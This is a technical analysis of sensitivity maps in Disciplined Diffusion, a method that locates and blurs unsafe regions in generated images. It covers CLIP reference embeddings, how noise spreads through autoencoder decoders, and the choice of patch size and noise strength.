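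Another option is to set $r$ to the average embedding of unsafe images, which puts it on the same side of the gap as the images scored against it. However, *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that CLIP's training compares images only with texts and leaves the similarity between two images unconstrained. Image embeddings also tend to be similar whatever the images show. In Liang and colleagues' sample of everyday photographs, the average cosine between two CLIP image embeddings was 0.47. Noise that merely makes a patch look less like a photograph could therefore lower the similarity to an image average.

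Subtracting a safe reference from an unsafe one removes much of this shared content. If $r = r_{\text{unsafe}} - r_{\text{safe}}$ and the program scores images with the dot product, the drop for a patch is its drop against the unsafe reference minus its drop against the safe one. Suppose that noise over a painted forest lowers both similarities by 0.03, while noise over a nude figure lowers the unsafe similarity by 0.05 and the safe one by 0.01. The forest then gets 0 and the figure gets 0.04. If both references come from text, they also have similar positions along $v$, so the subtraction removes most of the remaining effect of the gap.

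Image editing provides some support for this approach. Ramesh and colleagues turned a picture of an adult lion into one of a cub by moving its embedding along the difference between two caption embeddings. *Towards Counterfactual Image Manipulation via CLIP* (2022) uses differences because meaningless pixel changes can make a plain CLIP score misleading, which is also a problem for noisy patches. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) removes directions in CLIP's weights that a language model labelled as encoding unsafe content, which suggests that such content is at least partly separable from the rest.

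Disciplined Diffusion could use the benign neighbours it already retrieves for the safety score as a safe reference, with almost no extra computation. Ideally, the safe reference would describe the same scene without the unsafe part, but the nearest benign prompts may not. No one seems to have compared maps from all these kinds of reference on the same images.

### Unexpected cues and written text

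Even with a well-chosen $r$, CLIP can score an image highly for the wrong reason. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for such cases using class names. They split CLIP's image embeddings into thousands of components and flagged those that contributed far more to an image's similarity to the class name than they did for genuine members of the class. After checking the results by hand, they listed 76 cases involving words with several meanings (such as "crane"), 78 involving compound nouns, 21 involving writing in the image and 57 involving spurious correlations.

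Longer class descriptions helped with ambiguous words but not with spurious correlations. The help with ambiguity favours building $r$ from full prompts instead of one word. Classifiers trained on image embeddings handled ambiguity and writing better but relied more on spurious correlations. One such classifier used a red tint as evidence against melanoma, and adding red to the images cut its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent. An average of unsafe images might pick up similar shortcuts, perhaps responding to skin-coloured walls or fabric.

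Text in an image can override the pictured object in CLIP's classification. In an example from Ramesh and colleagues, CLIP gave an apple with an "iPod" label a 99.98 per cent probability of being an iPod, although a "pizza" label had much less effect. *Dyslexify* (2025) attributes this weakness to CLIP's reliance on text as its training signal. The weakness is also widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26 per cent on average.

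On a sensitivity map, an explicit word on a poster could therefore produce a larger drop than a nude figure beside it, and the program would blur the poster. Harmless writing could have the opposite effect if it lowers the original similarity to $r$. This is a greater concern for newer generators that can produce legible text, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 rarely does.

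## Whether noise in one latent patch stays in one image region

A good reference embedding makes the similarity drops meaningful, but it doesn't tie them to a place in the picture. For that, the method relies on an assumption about the decoder, namely that noise in patch $(i,j)$ of the latent changes only the pixels that line up with the patch. If $P_{ij}$ is that square of pixels, the assumption says that

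$$D(z_{ij}^{\oplus}) = D(z^{(0)}) \quad \text{at every pixel outside } P_{ij}$$

If noise in one latent patch stays within the matching square of the image, nothing outside that square can have caused the drop. Zhang and colleagues rely on this assumption without stating it when they read a large drop as "showing that the original patch contributes to harmful content" and later blur the matching pixels.

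With any decoder of this kind, noise in one latent patch does not stay entirely within one image region. Whether this makes a sensitivity map unusable depends on how far the changes spread and how strong they are outside that region.

### How a change spreads through the decoder

Most of the decoder's layers are convolutions, which compute each output value from a 3 × 3 block of neighbouring inputs. One changed position therefore affects a 3 × 3 block after one convolution and a 5 × 5 block after two. Between groups of convolutions, the decoder doubles the width of its grid, which also doubles the width of the affected area.

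The influence field of a latent position is the area of the image that can change when that position changes. Counting layers gives its width for Stable Diffusion's decoder. The first five convolutions widen a single position to 11. Six more make it 23, the first doubling makes it 46, and the next convolution makes it 48. Repeating the sequence of six convolutions, a doubling and one convolution widens it to 122 and then to 270, and the last seven convolutions bring it to 284 pixels. A latent position that nominally covers a width of 8 pixels can therefore affect a square more than half as wide as a 512-pixel image.

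Convolutions at least have a fixed reach. The decoder also contains normalisation layers, called GroupNorm, which have none. Each one divides its channels into groups and rescales every value $a$ in a group:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{a - \mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

The mean $\mu_g$ and standard deviation $\sigma_g$ come from the whole grid, so noise in one patch alters them and with them every other value in the group. For example, suppose that noise leaves the mean alone but makes the variance inside one patch four times as large as elsewhere. With $N = 8$, the patch is 1/64 of the grid, and all values outside it shrink by about 2 per cent. With $N = 4$, they shrink by about 8 per cent. (Later layers can partly undo this.)

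Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) encountered this effect in *UltraFlash* when they decoded very large images piece by piece. A piece with bright sky and a piece with dark ground have different statistics, so the same latent values decoded to different pixels depending on which piece they were in. This caused visible seams, with jumps in colour and brightness.

The decoder's middle block also has a self-attention layer, where every position takes in information from every other, so in principle noise in one patch could affect the whole image. But madebyollin notes that this layer in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder "doesn't do very much" and that users can switch it off to save time. Long-range effects are therefore more likely to come from normalisation.

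### Measurements on the FLUX autoencoder

Bradbury and Zhong (2025), in *Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, measured how far a change at one latent position spreads through the decoded image in FLUX, a newer family of image generators. They encoded 256 × 256 pixel images, added 0.001 to all channels at a single latent position, decoded the result and recorded how much each pixel changed. For each of 384 such probes, they found the radius around the position that contained a given share of the total change, which they call its energy (presumably the sum of the squared changes).

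Half of the energy fell within a radius of 4.4 per cent of the image's diagonal (about 16 pixels), and 90 per cent fell within 29.1 per cent (105 pixels). Bradbury and Zhong describe a bright core on top of a faint "blanket" that covers the whole image and seems to follow high-contrast structures.

The effect of the noise reaches much of the image, but it is weak away from the patch. A circle with a radius of 16 pixels contains about 800 pixels, while one with a radius of 105 contains about 34,600, more than half the image. For a position near the centre, the average energy per pixel between the two circles is therefore about 50 times lower than inside the smaller one.

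Bradbury and Zhong also calculated a theoretical influence field of 536 pixels, leaving out the attention layer, but this looks too high. They separately calculated that each pixel depends on a block of latent positions 35.5 wide. At 8 pixels per position, that gives an influence field of 284 pixels, which matches the result of the layer count above. Their formula for the 536-pixel figure seems to count the upsampling twice. The measured radii don't depend on that formula.

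These results may not apply directly to a sensitivity map, because the noise in a patch is much stronger than 0.001 and covers many positions at once. If the decoder responded linearly, the expected energies from independent noise at different positions would add up, and the results would carry over. Even a position in the exact centre of a patch 128 pixels wide would then send more than 10 per cent of its energy outside the patch, assuming that the radii stay the same in pixels for a larger image, which Bradbury and Zhong didn't test. With strong noise the response won't be linear, and the spread could be larger or smaller.

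The energy of a change also doesn't measure its effect on CLIP. A faint change over the whole picture may hardly move the image embedding, whereas a stronger change just outside the patch could move it a lot.

In another experiment, Bradbury and Zhong combined the latents of two images under a mask and compared the decoded result with the same combination made in pixels. The error was largest at the edge of the mask and faded slowly on both sides. In some pictures, the background also changed colour far from the mask. Noise in one patch creates a similar abrupt edge in the latent, so a harmless patch next to a nude figure can get a positive value because some of its noise spills onto the figure. In the invented example with a 4 × 4 grid, all five patches with a drop of 0.01 touch the central block, and spillover alone could explain those drops.

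The encoder also mixes positions. When Bradbury and Zhong changed a single pixel and encoded the image, half of the energy in the latent fell within about 33 pixels of the changed pixel and 90 per cent within 129. A patch of a re-encoded latent therefore already carries some information about pixels outside its own square.

### The older Stable Diffusion autoencoder

The autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the main test model for Disciplined Diffusion, may be more local than that of FLUX. Bradbury and Zhong write that the decoders of Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL had "relatively narrow" receptive fields, which is why treating latents like small pictures worked well enough, but they give no measurements for these decoders. The Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX decoders have the same arrangement of convolutions, so any difference must come from the trained weights. If they are right, maps made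 with version 1.4 are sharper than the FLUX measurements would lead one to expect, but the same method would lose precision on newer generators.

Khan, Reynaud and Kainz (2024) provide some support for locality in *Noise Crystallization and Liquid Noise*. They encoded a picture, shifted its latent sideways, wrapping it around at the edges, and decoded it. The scene no longer made sense as a whole, but the decoder still rendered its parts properly. They conclude that local content matters more to the autoencoder than global content.

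That test is good evidence that the decoder doesn't need a coherent scene, but it can't rule out that a change in one place affects the rest of the image. Shifting a latent rearranges its values without changing them, so the statistics in the normalisation layers stay almost the same. The attention layer has no information about position, so its output is also nearly the same, only shifted.

In early 2024, a widely read Reddit post claimed that the autoencoder was "smuggling global information about the image through a few pixels" of the latent. The post argued that this happened because CompVis had made a mistake with the KL divergence, a penalty that is supposed to keep the latents close to a standard normal distribution.

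In a rebuttal, Smith accepts the post's observations, including that changing the values for one 8 × 8 patch can influence other patches, but argues that the post didn't show how large the effect was and that its single example could mislead. Smith also says the weak penalty was deliberate, because the developers put exact reconstruction ahead of a tidy latent space. madebyollin describes the problem more mildly, as an "annoying bright spot" in the encoder's output that gets worse with larger images.

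Later that year, *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives* (2024) tested this directly by adding the same amount of noise, with half the variance of the latents, at different latent positions and decoding each version. The error was small and local at some positions, but larger and spread across the whole image at others. The paper mentions "many cases" of image-wide error but gives no count, so it doesn't show how common they are.

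The paper concludes that some positions hold high-level information about the picture, but there is also a simpler explanation. In the deeper layers of several decoders, including Stable Diffusion 1.4's, the paper found small spots where the activations were orders of magnitude larger than everywhere else. A few such values can largely determine $\sigma_g$ for their group, so changing them would rescale all the others and shift the whole image, even if the spot held no information about it.

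An experiment could distinguish these explanations by adding noise at each of the 4,096 positions in turn and decoding each noised latent twice, once normally and once with $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ fixed at their values for the intact latent. If the global errors disappear in the second version, normalisation is responsible. Repeating this for a few hundred images would also show how common the special positions are.

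Either explanation creates the same problem for a sensitivity map. Noise in a patch with a special position degrades the whole picture, including the unsafe part, so the similarity falls and the map marks that patch even if the patch shows only an empty wall. Re-encoding the image, as Disciplined Diffusion does, can also add a bright spot that wasn't in the generator's own latent.

### Equal noise with unequal effects

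Even if every change stayed inside its own square, the decoder would still amplify the noise more in some patches than in others. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, give the mathematics for a whole latent. For weak noise of strength $\sigma$,

$$D(z + \sigma\varepsilon) \approx D(z) + \sigma J\varepsilon$$

where the matrix $J$, the decoder's Jacobian, records how fast each pixel value changes with each number in the latent. The expected squared change in the image is then $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(JJ^\top)$. Li and colleagues use this trace as a measure of how sensitive the decoder is around a given latent.

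The same reasoning works for one patch. If $J_k$ is the column of $J$ that belongs to the latent number $k$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(z_{ij}^{\oplus}) - D(z^{(0)})\rVert^2 \approx \beta^2 A_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = \sum_{k \in \text{patch } (i,j)} \lVert J_k\rVert^2$$

The factor $A_{ij}$ is the patch's amplification. If two patches contribute equally to the unsafe impression but one has four times the amplification, the same noise changes the picture twice as much (in root-mean-square terms) when added to that patch, and the map will probably show a larger drop there. A high value can therefore reflect the decoder rather than the content.

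The amplification varies in practice. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* studies attacks meant to detect whether an image was in a model's training data. It reports that visually complex images tend to lie where the decoder distorts the latent space more, as measured from the same Jacobian. It also reports that individual latent numbers differed in their influence on the output. On a subset of ImageNet photographs, dropping the 40 per cent with the least influence raised an attack's score from 69.7 to 72.6, where guessing scores 50. Keeping only the 10 per cent with the least influence lowered the score to 54.7.

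The finding about complexity comes from comparing whole images, but it may well apply to regions within one image too. If so, patterned fabric, hair and leaves would get larger values than smooth surfaces. That would be a problem for a method that mainly looks for bare skin, because skin is smooth.

A program can correct for this with pictures it already has, by dividing each drop by the amount the image changed:

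$$\Delta'_{ij} = \frac{\Delta_{ij}}{\lVert \hat{x}_{ij} - \tilde{x}\rVert}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the image decoded from the latent without noise. A small denominator amplifies random variation in the drop, so the denominator needs a lower limit. Pixel differences are also only a rough guide to what affects CLIP's output.

The alternative is to equalise the effect beforehand by giving weaker noise to patches with high amplification. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* describes an efficient way to estimate the amplification factors. The program fills an image-sized array $v$ with random noise and uses backpropagation to compute $g = J^\top v$. The average of $g_k^2$ over several draws approximates $\lVert J_k\rVert^2$. Each backward pass covers every position in the latent, so a few dozen passes could be enough for the entire grid. However, this requires gradients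 from the decoder, which the original version of the method does not need.

### Noise damages content without removing it

The method adds noise to a patch's values instead of replacing them, so a drop in similarity reflects both the partial loss of the original content and CLIP's reaction to the damage.

How much of the content survives depends on the noise strength. Khan and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts a pixel's colour from the four latent channels of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and found that all four contribute to colour. The size of their weights suggests that they used rescaled latents. According to the formula, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each channel shifts red by about 63 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, green by 69 and blue by 95, which would cover a patch in strong coloured blotches. The same noise added to the raw latent shifts the colours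 by only 11 to 17 levels, so a figure may remain easy to recognise.

The decoder never learned to handle blotches like these. Its training added some random noise to the latents, but madebyollin notes that the variances are tiny and that leaving the noise out usually makes no difference. Li and colleagues found similarly tiny noise in a small autoencoder they trained with the usual weak penalty. Its variance was about $10^{-8}$, which is a standard deviation of about 0.0001. They argue that a decoder trained this way works only in a narrow region, and that even small random deviations can push a latent out of it.

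A change in training that raised the variance to 0.06 also improved the FID of a generator trained on the latents from 23.1 to 18.9, though the autoencoder reproduced images slightly less exactly. This autoencoder compresses each side by a factor of 16, so the numbers don't transfer directly to Stable Diffusion 1.4. A more tolerant decoder would help sensitivity maps by producing cleaner pictures from noisy latents, but it would do this partly by responding less to the noise, so the program would have to add more noise to hide anything.

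Khan and colleagues found that the decoder processes pure noise in a "semi-predictable way". It produced a pattern of dark-edged cells from partly denoised latents, and reducing the variance of the latent made the pattern fade.

Such patterns could raise or lower the similarity CLIP measures, so the sign of a harmless patch's value isn't obvious. A blotchy patch may lower the image's similarity to any reference, safe or unsafe, which would give harmless patches positive values. But CLIP learned from internet pictures, and many of those with a blurred or pixelated area are censored nudes. Noise over a harmless part of a figure could conceivably make the image look more like one of these, though this is unlikely to be the main effect.

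### Keeping the change local and the picture plausible

Spillover has a cheap cure. After decoding a noisy latent, the program can copy only the pixels inside the patch's square into the image decoded without noise:

$$x'_{ij} = (1 - P_{ij}) \odot \tilde{x} + P_{ij} \odot \hat{x}_{ij}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is 1 inside the square and 0 outside it. The image outside the square is then identical to the original, so only changes inside the square can affect CLIP's output. This holds even for latent positions where noise would otherwise change the whole image. The drawback is a hard edge around the square, which is another artefact that can affect CLIP's output.

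The program can also limit the spread inside the decoder. Lai and colleagues removed their seams, without retraining, by recording the normalisation statistics from the four corner pieces of an image and reusing them for the rest. For a sensitivity map, the program would record the statistics while decoding the intact latent and reuse them for every noisy version. If the attention layer were also switched off, changes could spread only as far as the convolutions carry them. Some noise would still spill into neighbouring patches, but there would be no hard edge.

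Neither fix makes the noisy patch itself look natural, so the program could give less weight to drops from pictures that look abnormal. To detect them, it could encode each noisy picture again and treat a large change in the latent as a warning sign. Khan and colleagues found that the colours of decoded noise changed most on the first pass through the decoder and encoder, while natural images showed no such jump.

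This takes one extra encoding per patch. More seriously, strong noise hides the content best but looks the least natural, so the weighting would suppress the measurements in which the unsafe content had disappeared. It seems safer to use the weights to choose among several noise draws in the same patch than to compare different patches.

Inpainting goes further by replacing the patch with plausible content, much as Zintgraf and colleagues did. A diffusion model repaints the square to match its surroundings, and the program scores the result. This removes the original content completely, and the new picture should be a normal input for CLIP.

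It needs far more computation, however. With $N = 8$ and 50 denoising steps, a map takes 3,200 passes through the U-Net, compared with 64 decodings for the noise method. The model may also regenerate what was there. If the patch lies in the middle of a nude figure, the model may fill it with skin to match the surrounding area. The similarity then stays the same, and the map misses the centre of the figure. A prompt that asks for clothing would prevent this, but the drop in similarity would then include the effect of the added clothes.

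Inpainting can also leave seams if the program combines the old and new latents under a mask. Bradbury and Zhong tested the usual way of doing this at 1024 pixels, using the same combination made in pixels as the reference. For masks with sharp edges, it reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.4 decibels, while a small network they trained for the task reached 35.7. Pasting the repainted square into the original pixels avoids mixing latents.

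Replacing the patch with an average of nearby latent values would take much less compute, but averages can themselves be off-distribution. *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives* shrank latents and enlarged them again. Repeating the nearest values gave pictures closer to the original than smooth interpolation did, even though the repeated values had the larger numerical error.

Copying a block of latent values from a harmless part of the same image may be a better compromise. The encoder produced those values, the original content disappears completely, and each patch still needs only one decoding. Khan and colleagues decoded shifted latents, and their results suggest that the decoder can handle a misplaced block. The program would first have to know which part of the image is harmless, though it could try blocks from several places and take the median drop.

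## Patch size, noise strength and number of noise draws

Computing a sensitivity map requires choosing the grid size $N$, the noise strength $\beta$ and the number of noise draws per patch, $m$. Zhang and colleagues give no values for $N$ or $\beta$ and apparently use a single draw. The three choices share the same limited computing time, and a poor value for any one can spoil the map.

### The cost of a finer grid

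Every draw in every patch needs its own decoding and its own pass through CLIP's image encoder, and the original image needs one more pass. A map therefore takes $N^2 m$ decodings and $N^2 m + 1$ CLIP passes. For a 512 × 512 image with a 64 × 64 latent and one draw per patch, the numbers are:

| $N$ | Latent positions per patch | Pixels per patch | Patch width after resizing for CLIP | Decodings | CLIP passes |
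|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 × 16 = 256 | 128 × 128 = 16,384 | 56 pixels | 16 | 17 |
| 8 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | 28 pixels | 64 | 65 |
| 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 14 pixels | 256 | 257 |
| 32 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 16 × 16 = 256 | 7 pixels | 1,024 | 1,025 |

Doubling $N$ quadruples the amount of computation, and ten draws take ten times as much as one. With $N = 16$ and $m = 10$, the program has to decode 2,560 pictures.

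The fourth column assumes that CLIP takes 224 × 224 pixel images, as most versions do, so the program first shrinks the image to less than half its width. The ViT-L/14 version then cuts the result into squares 14 pixels wide. A patch fills exactly one of these squares when $N = 16$ but only a quarter of one when $N = 32$.

Scoring the latent directly would avoid the decodings. Becker, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP*, trained a version of CLIP whose image encoder takes a 64 × 64 × 4 latent instead of a picture. They tested it in a procedure that adjusts a generator's starting noise over 50 steps to raise a score. Leaving out the decoder cut the time per image by about 21 per cent, from 11.59 to 9.11 seconds on an A100 graphics card.

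That saving is 0.05 seconds per step, which covers both decoding a 512 × 512 image and passing gradients back through the decoder, so decoding alone should take less. At 0.05 seconds per decoding, a map with one draw would need about 3 seconds of decoding when $N = 8$ and about 50 seconds when $N = 32$. The relative saving would probably exceed 21 per cent for a map, because the test procedure also ran the generator at every step.

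Latent-CLIP recognises content about as well as ordinary CLIP. The smaller of its two versions classified 68.8 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, while two ordinary CLIP models of similar size scored 66.5 and 72.8 per cent. Latent-CLIP also responds to unsafe content. When Becker and colleagues used it to steer a generator away from a written list of harmful concepts, the share of I2P prompts that produced inappropriate images fell from 32 to 16 per cent. Steering with ordinary CLIP reduced the share to 19 per cent.

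One of their comparisons is relevant to the re-encoding step in Disciplined Diffusion. On generated images, the smaller version was right 81.7 per cent of the time with the generator's own latents and 82.0 per cent with latents that had been decoded and re-encoded. Re-encoding seems to do little harm to object recognition, though this result doesn't rule out small shifts in similarity.

Several things stand in the way of using Latent-CLIP for sensitivity maps:

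- It learned from the latents of intact images. A latent with a block of noise would be an off-distribution input, and nobody has tested how the scores respond to one.
- It works only with the autoencoder of SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model. Latents from version 1.4 have the same shape but come from a different autoencoder, so they would need a newly trained network. Training the smaller version took 128 A100 cards more than four days, and early attempts to adapt an existing CLIP model gave worse results.
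- Its input size is fixed, so it can't take the larger latents that SDXL produces at its normal resolution.
- The reference embedding would have to come from Latent-CLIP's own text encoder.

On the other hand, it would remove one source of error, because without a decoder the noise could not spread into neighbouring parts of a picture. The smaller version also cuts the latent into blocks of 8 × 8 positions, so with $N = 8$ each noisy patch would fill exactly one block.

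### Patch sizes in occlusion studies

Researchers have had to choose a patch size since they began sliding grey squares over photographs. Zintgraf and colleagues chose 10-pixel windows as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. To their surprise, removing a single pixel had a measurable effect on the classifier. However, the positive and negative signs were hard to interpret at that size, and very large windows gave blurry maps.

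*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), an earlier version of the work, reports that the most relevant 5 per cent of pixels in the single-pixel maps lay mainly along the outlines of objects. Such a map would suit a study of how classifiers work, but blurring only the outline of a nude figure leaves the nudity visible.

Other researchers tried grey squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on a picture of a cat and a dog, and chose 35 pixels for much the same reason as Zintgraf and colleagues. Both groups chose by how the maps looked, which is weak evidence about which size locates an object most accurately.

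In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) moved a 29-pixel-wide square across a 224-pixel image in 3-pixel steps. This produced a 66 × 66 map and took 4,356 classifier passes. They considered one-pixel steps too slow. They also compared maps made with squares of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels on 1,000 images from each of two datasets. The maps changed with the size of the square, but filling the square with plausible content from an inpainting network made them more consistent across sizes on two of three similarity measures.

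These widths are easier to compare with latent patches just before scoring, when every image is 224 pixels wide. At that scale, a 29-pixel square is about the size of a patch with $N = 8$, and a 35-pixel square is somewhat larger. Zintgraf and colleagues' 10-pixel windows fall between $N = 16$ and $N = 32$. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (Valois, Niinuma and Fukui, 2023) used 64-pixel squares, slightly larger than a patch with $N = 4$.

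The general trade-off should carry over to latents, since a patch still has to be large enough to hide something and small enough to show where it was, but the preferred values may differ.

Most of the classifiers in these studies returned probabilities, which can change a lot. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a grey square over part of a freight car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.39. CLIP similarity changes by hundredths, so random differences between noise draws could obscure an effect that would be easy to measure with a classifier. Weak latent noise also hides less than a grey square does. A window in the latent can move only in steps of 8 image pixels, and the decoder spreads the noise, which limits the useful resolution however small the patches are.

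### Patches that are too small or too large

When patches are too small, CLIP can recognise the content despite the noise. With $N = 32$, a torso measuring 160 × 160 pixels covers about 100 patches. Noise in one patch affects 1 per cent of the torso and appears as a smudge 7 pixels wide in the input to CLIP's image encoder. The similarity hardly falls, whichever patch receives the noise. The map may then show only scattered peaks where the decoder happened to amplify the noise.

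Large patches hide the content well but locate it poorly. Suppose a 100 × 100 pixel exposed area, about 4 per cent of the image, is centred where four patches meet. With $N = 4$, all four patches should show a drop, and blurring them removes a quarter of the image. With $N = 8$, the four patches around the same point make up only 6 per cent of the image. A large patch may also contain a face, some clothing and an exposed chest, and a single number for the whole patch doesn't distinguish between them.

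Large patches can even lower the score where they cover nothing relevant. Agarwal and Nguyen moved a 53-pixel grey square around 1,000 photographs. When the square lay outside the object's bounding box, the classifier's output probability still changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when an inpainting network filled the square. Large blocks of decoded noise could have the same effect.

Given these problems, $N = 8$ looks like a reasonable starting point for a figure that fills much of a 512-pixel image. A small figure in the background would need a finer grid, but the same problems probably stop the method from working at $N = 32$. The right value depends on the size of the unsafe area, which isn't known in advance.

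### Content spread over several patches

Testing one patch at a time understates the effect of repeated content. Suppose an image contains two nude figures, and the similarity is 0.30 when CLIP can recognise at least one of them and 0.22 when it can recognise neither. Hiding either figure alone then gives a score of 0, although hiding both would lower the similarity by 0.08. Fine grids create the same problem within a single figure, because each patch of skin has many similar neighbours.

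Valois and colleagues describe a measure from the theory of causation that takes such cases into account. The responsibility of a part of the image is

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other parts that one must cover first, without changing the output, before covering this part changes it. A lone nude figure that fits into one patch has $k = 0$ and a responsibility of 1. Two interchangeable figures have $k = 1$ and a responsibility of 1/2 each, and three have 1/3. A map made one patch at a time can find only parts with $k = 0$. Finding $k$ exactly would mean testing an enormous number of combinations, so practical methods use shortcuts.

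**Overlapping patches.** The program can move a patch by less than its width and give each position the average drop of all the patches that contain it. With patches 8 positions wide and steps of 4, a 64 × 64 latent needs 15 × 15 = 225 decodings, fewer than the 256 for $N = 16$. Each patch is still large enough to hide something, and the map has values for blocks 4 positions wide. This helps when an unsafe area crosses a patch boundary, but two figures far apart still never receive noise together.

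Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, made maps this way for 32-pixel images. They added noise to the pixels in a 5-pixel-wide window, moved the window one pixel at a time and averaged the drops, keeping their signs. The window was about 16 per cent of the image's width, the same share as a 35-pixel square in a 224-pixel image.

Computing maps at several patch sizes, with $N = 4$, 8 and 16, takes 336 decodings per noise draw. The coarse map can reveal a torso that the finer maps miss because the parts outside any one small patch are still enough for detection. The finer maps can then narrow down its position. Larger patches give larger drops, so the program has to rescale each map before combining them, for example by dividing it by the typical drop for patches known to be harmless.

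A variant that needs fewer decodings starts with $N = 4$ and subdivides only the patches with a clear drop. If four of the 16 patches show one, testing their quarters takes 16 more decodings instead of 64. But this variant never retests a region that the coarse map missed.

**Random combinations.** RISE hides many regions at once, and a program can do the same with latent noise. Suppose it adds noise to each patch with probability 1/2 and compares the pictures where a given patch has noise with those where it doesn't. In the example above, when noise covers one figure, it also covers the other in half of the pictures, so the average similarity is 0.26. When the first figure is clear, the similarity is always 0.30. Each figure therefore gets a value of 0.04, the difference between the two, and the background gets 0 on average.

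About 200 pictures would be enough to estimate these values with a standard error of 0.005 if nothing else affected the similarity. Real pictures vary for many other reasons, and experience with RISE suggests that far more would be needed. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, found that with fewer than about 6 grid cells per side, RISE maps settled quickly but were coarse. With more than 12 cells per side, they stayed noisy unless the program used over 10,000 masks. Small cells also rarely covered a whole feature at once.

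Adding noise to half of the latent may leave CLIP little to recognise in any of the pictures. Adding it to only a fifth of the patches does less damage, but then both figures rarely have noise at the same time, and the value for each falls from 0.04 to 0.016.

**Repeated searches.** Sakowicz also describes a related method, GLAS. One variant of it removes the areas it has found and searches again, which helps when one prominent object "monopolizes" the map. Disciplined Diffusion could do the same by blurring the first region it finds and computing a second map from the blurred picture. But if two figures are fully interchangeable, the first map is empty and there is no region to blur, so random combinations are the better choice.

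### What the noise strength changes

The method measures something quite different with weak noise than with strong noise, so changing the noise strength does more than rescale the map. The following derivation has no published source and rests on a simplified model.

Let $F(z)$ be the similarity between $r$ and the picture decoded from a latent $z$. Let $g$ be the gradient of $F$ with respect to the numbers in one patch, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives for the same numbers. Suppose also that the program uses the image decoded without noise as its baseline, so that the round trip has no effect. For small $\beta$, the drop before clipping is

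$$d \approx -\beta\, g\cdot\varepsilon \;-\; \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top H\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ now contains only the noise inside the patch. When $\beta$ is very small, the first term dominates. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\beta\lVert g\rVert$, so it is positive half the time and negative half the time. Clipping turns the negative half into zeros, and the expected value becomes

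$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,d)\big] \approx \int_0^\infty \frac{t}{\beta\lVert g\rVert\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-t^2/(2\beta^2\lVert g\rVert^2)}\,dt = \frac{\beta\lVert g\rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\beta\lVert g\rVert$$

This value depends only on the gradient's length, not its direction. It therefore shows how strongly the similarity reacts to small changes in the patch, but not whether the patch's content raises or lowers it. Exposed skin and the clothing beside it could get the same value.

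A map from one weak draw is also unreliable. Each patch has a 50 per cent chance of getting exactly 0, whatever it contains. If one patch has a gradient twice as long as another's, the first patch gets the higher value in only 43 per cent of maps, the second in 32 per cent, and both get 0 in the remaining 25 per cent.

More draws help only if the program averages before it clips. If it clips each draw first, the average settles at $0.4\,\beta\lVert g\rVert$, and additional draws only measure the length of the gradient more precisely. If the program averages first, the positive and negative values of the linear term cancel, and what remains is the effect of curvature:

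$$\mathbb{E}[d] \approx -\frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

The sign of this average is useful because it is positive when random changes to the patch lower the similarity on average. This is plausible for a clearly drawn nude figure, which nearly any disturbance makes less recognisable. But the average shrinks with the square of $\beta$, while the random part shrinks only in proportion to $\beta$, so halving the noise strength quadruples the number of draws needed to detect the curvature.

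Using noise in opposite pairs avoids much of this computation. The program decodes the latent once with $\varepsilon$ and once with $-\varepsilon$ and averages the two drops. This cancels the linear terms exactly after two decodings, rather than on average over many.

As $\beta$ grows, the approximation breaks down and the test comes to resemble occlusion. For a latent rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the old and new values in a patch is roughly

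$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2}}$$

The correlation is 0.71 for $\beta = 1$, 0.32 for $\beta = 3$ and 0.10 for $\beta = 10$. Noise of strength 1 therefore leaves much of the original content in place, and hiding most of it takes a strength of about 3 or more. If the program adds noise to the raw latent, whose standard deviation is about 5.5, the correlation for $\beta = 1$ is 0.98. In that case, $\beta$ in the published formula would have to be about 16 to match a strength of 3 on the rescaled latent.

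Adding strong noise also makes the latent values unusually large. With $\beta = 3$, their standard deviation in the patch is about 3.2 times the normal one. Mixing the noise with the original values instead of adding it avoids this. Inside the patch, the program computes

$$z' = \sqrt{1-t}\;z + \sqrt{t}\;\varepsilon$$

on the rescaled latent, with $t$ between 0 and 1. At $t = 0$ the patch is unchanged, and at $t = 1$ nothing of the original remains, but the typical size of the values stays about the same throughout. The decoded patch still looks unnatural.

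In pixel space, replacing an object entirely with noise can hide it very effectively. Agarwal and Nguyen obscured the bird in each of 1,000 photographs in four ways and tested how often a classifier still named the right species. The classifier was right for 26.4 per cent of the photographs after blurring, 13.3 per cent with grey, 8.9 per cent with inpainting and 4.4 per cent with random noise. Inpainting removed the birds too, so the lower figure for noise may partly be due to the noise itself confusing the classifier.

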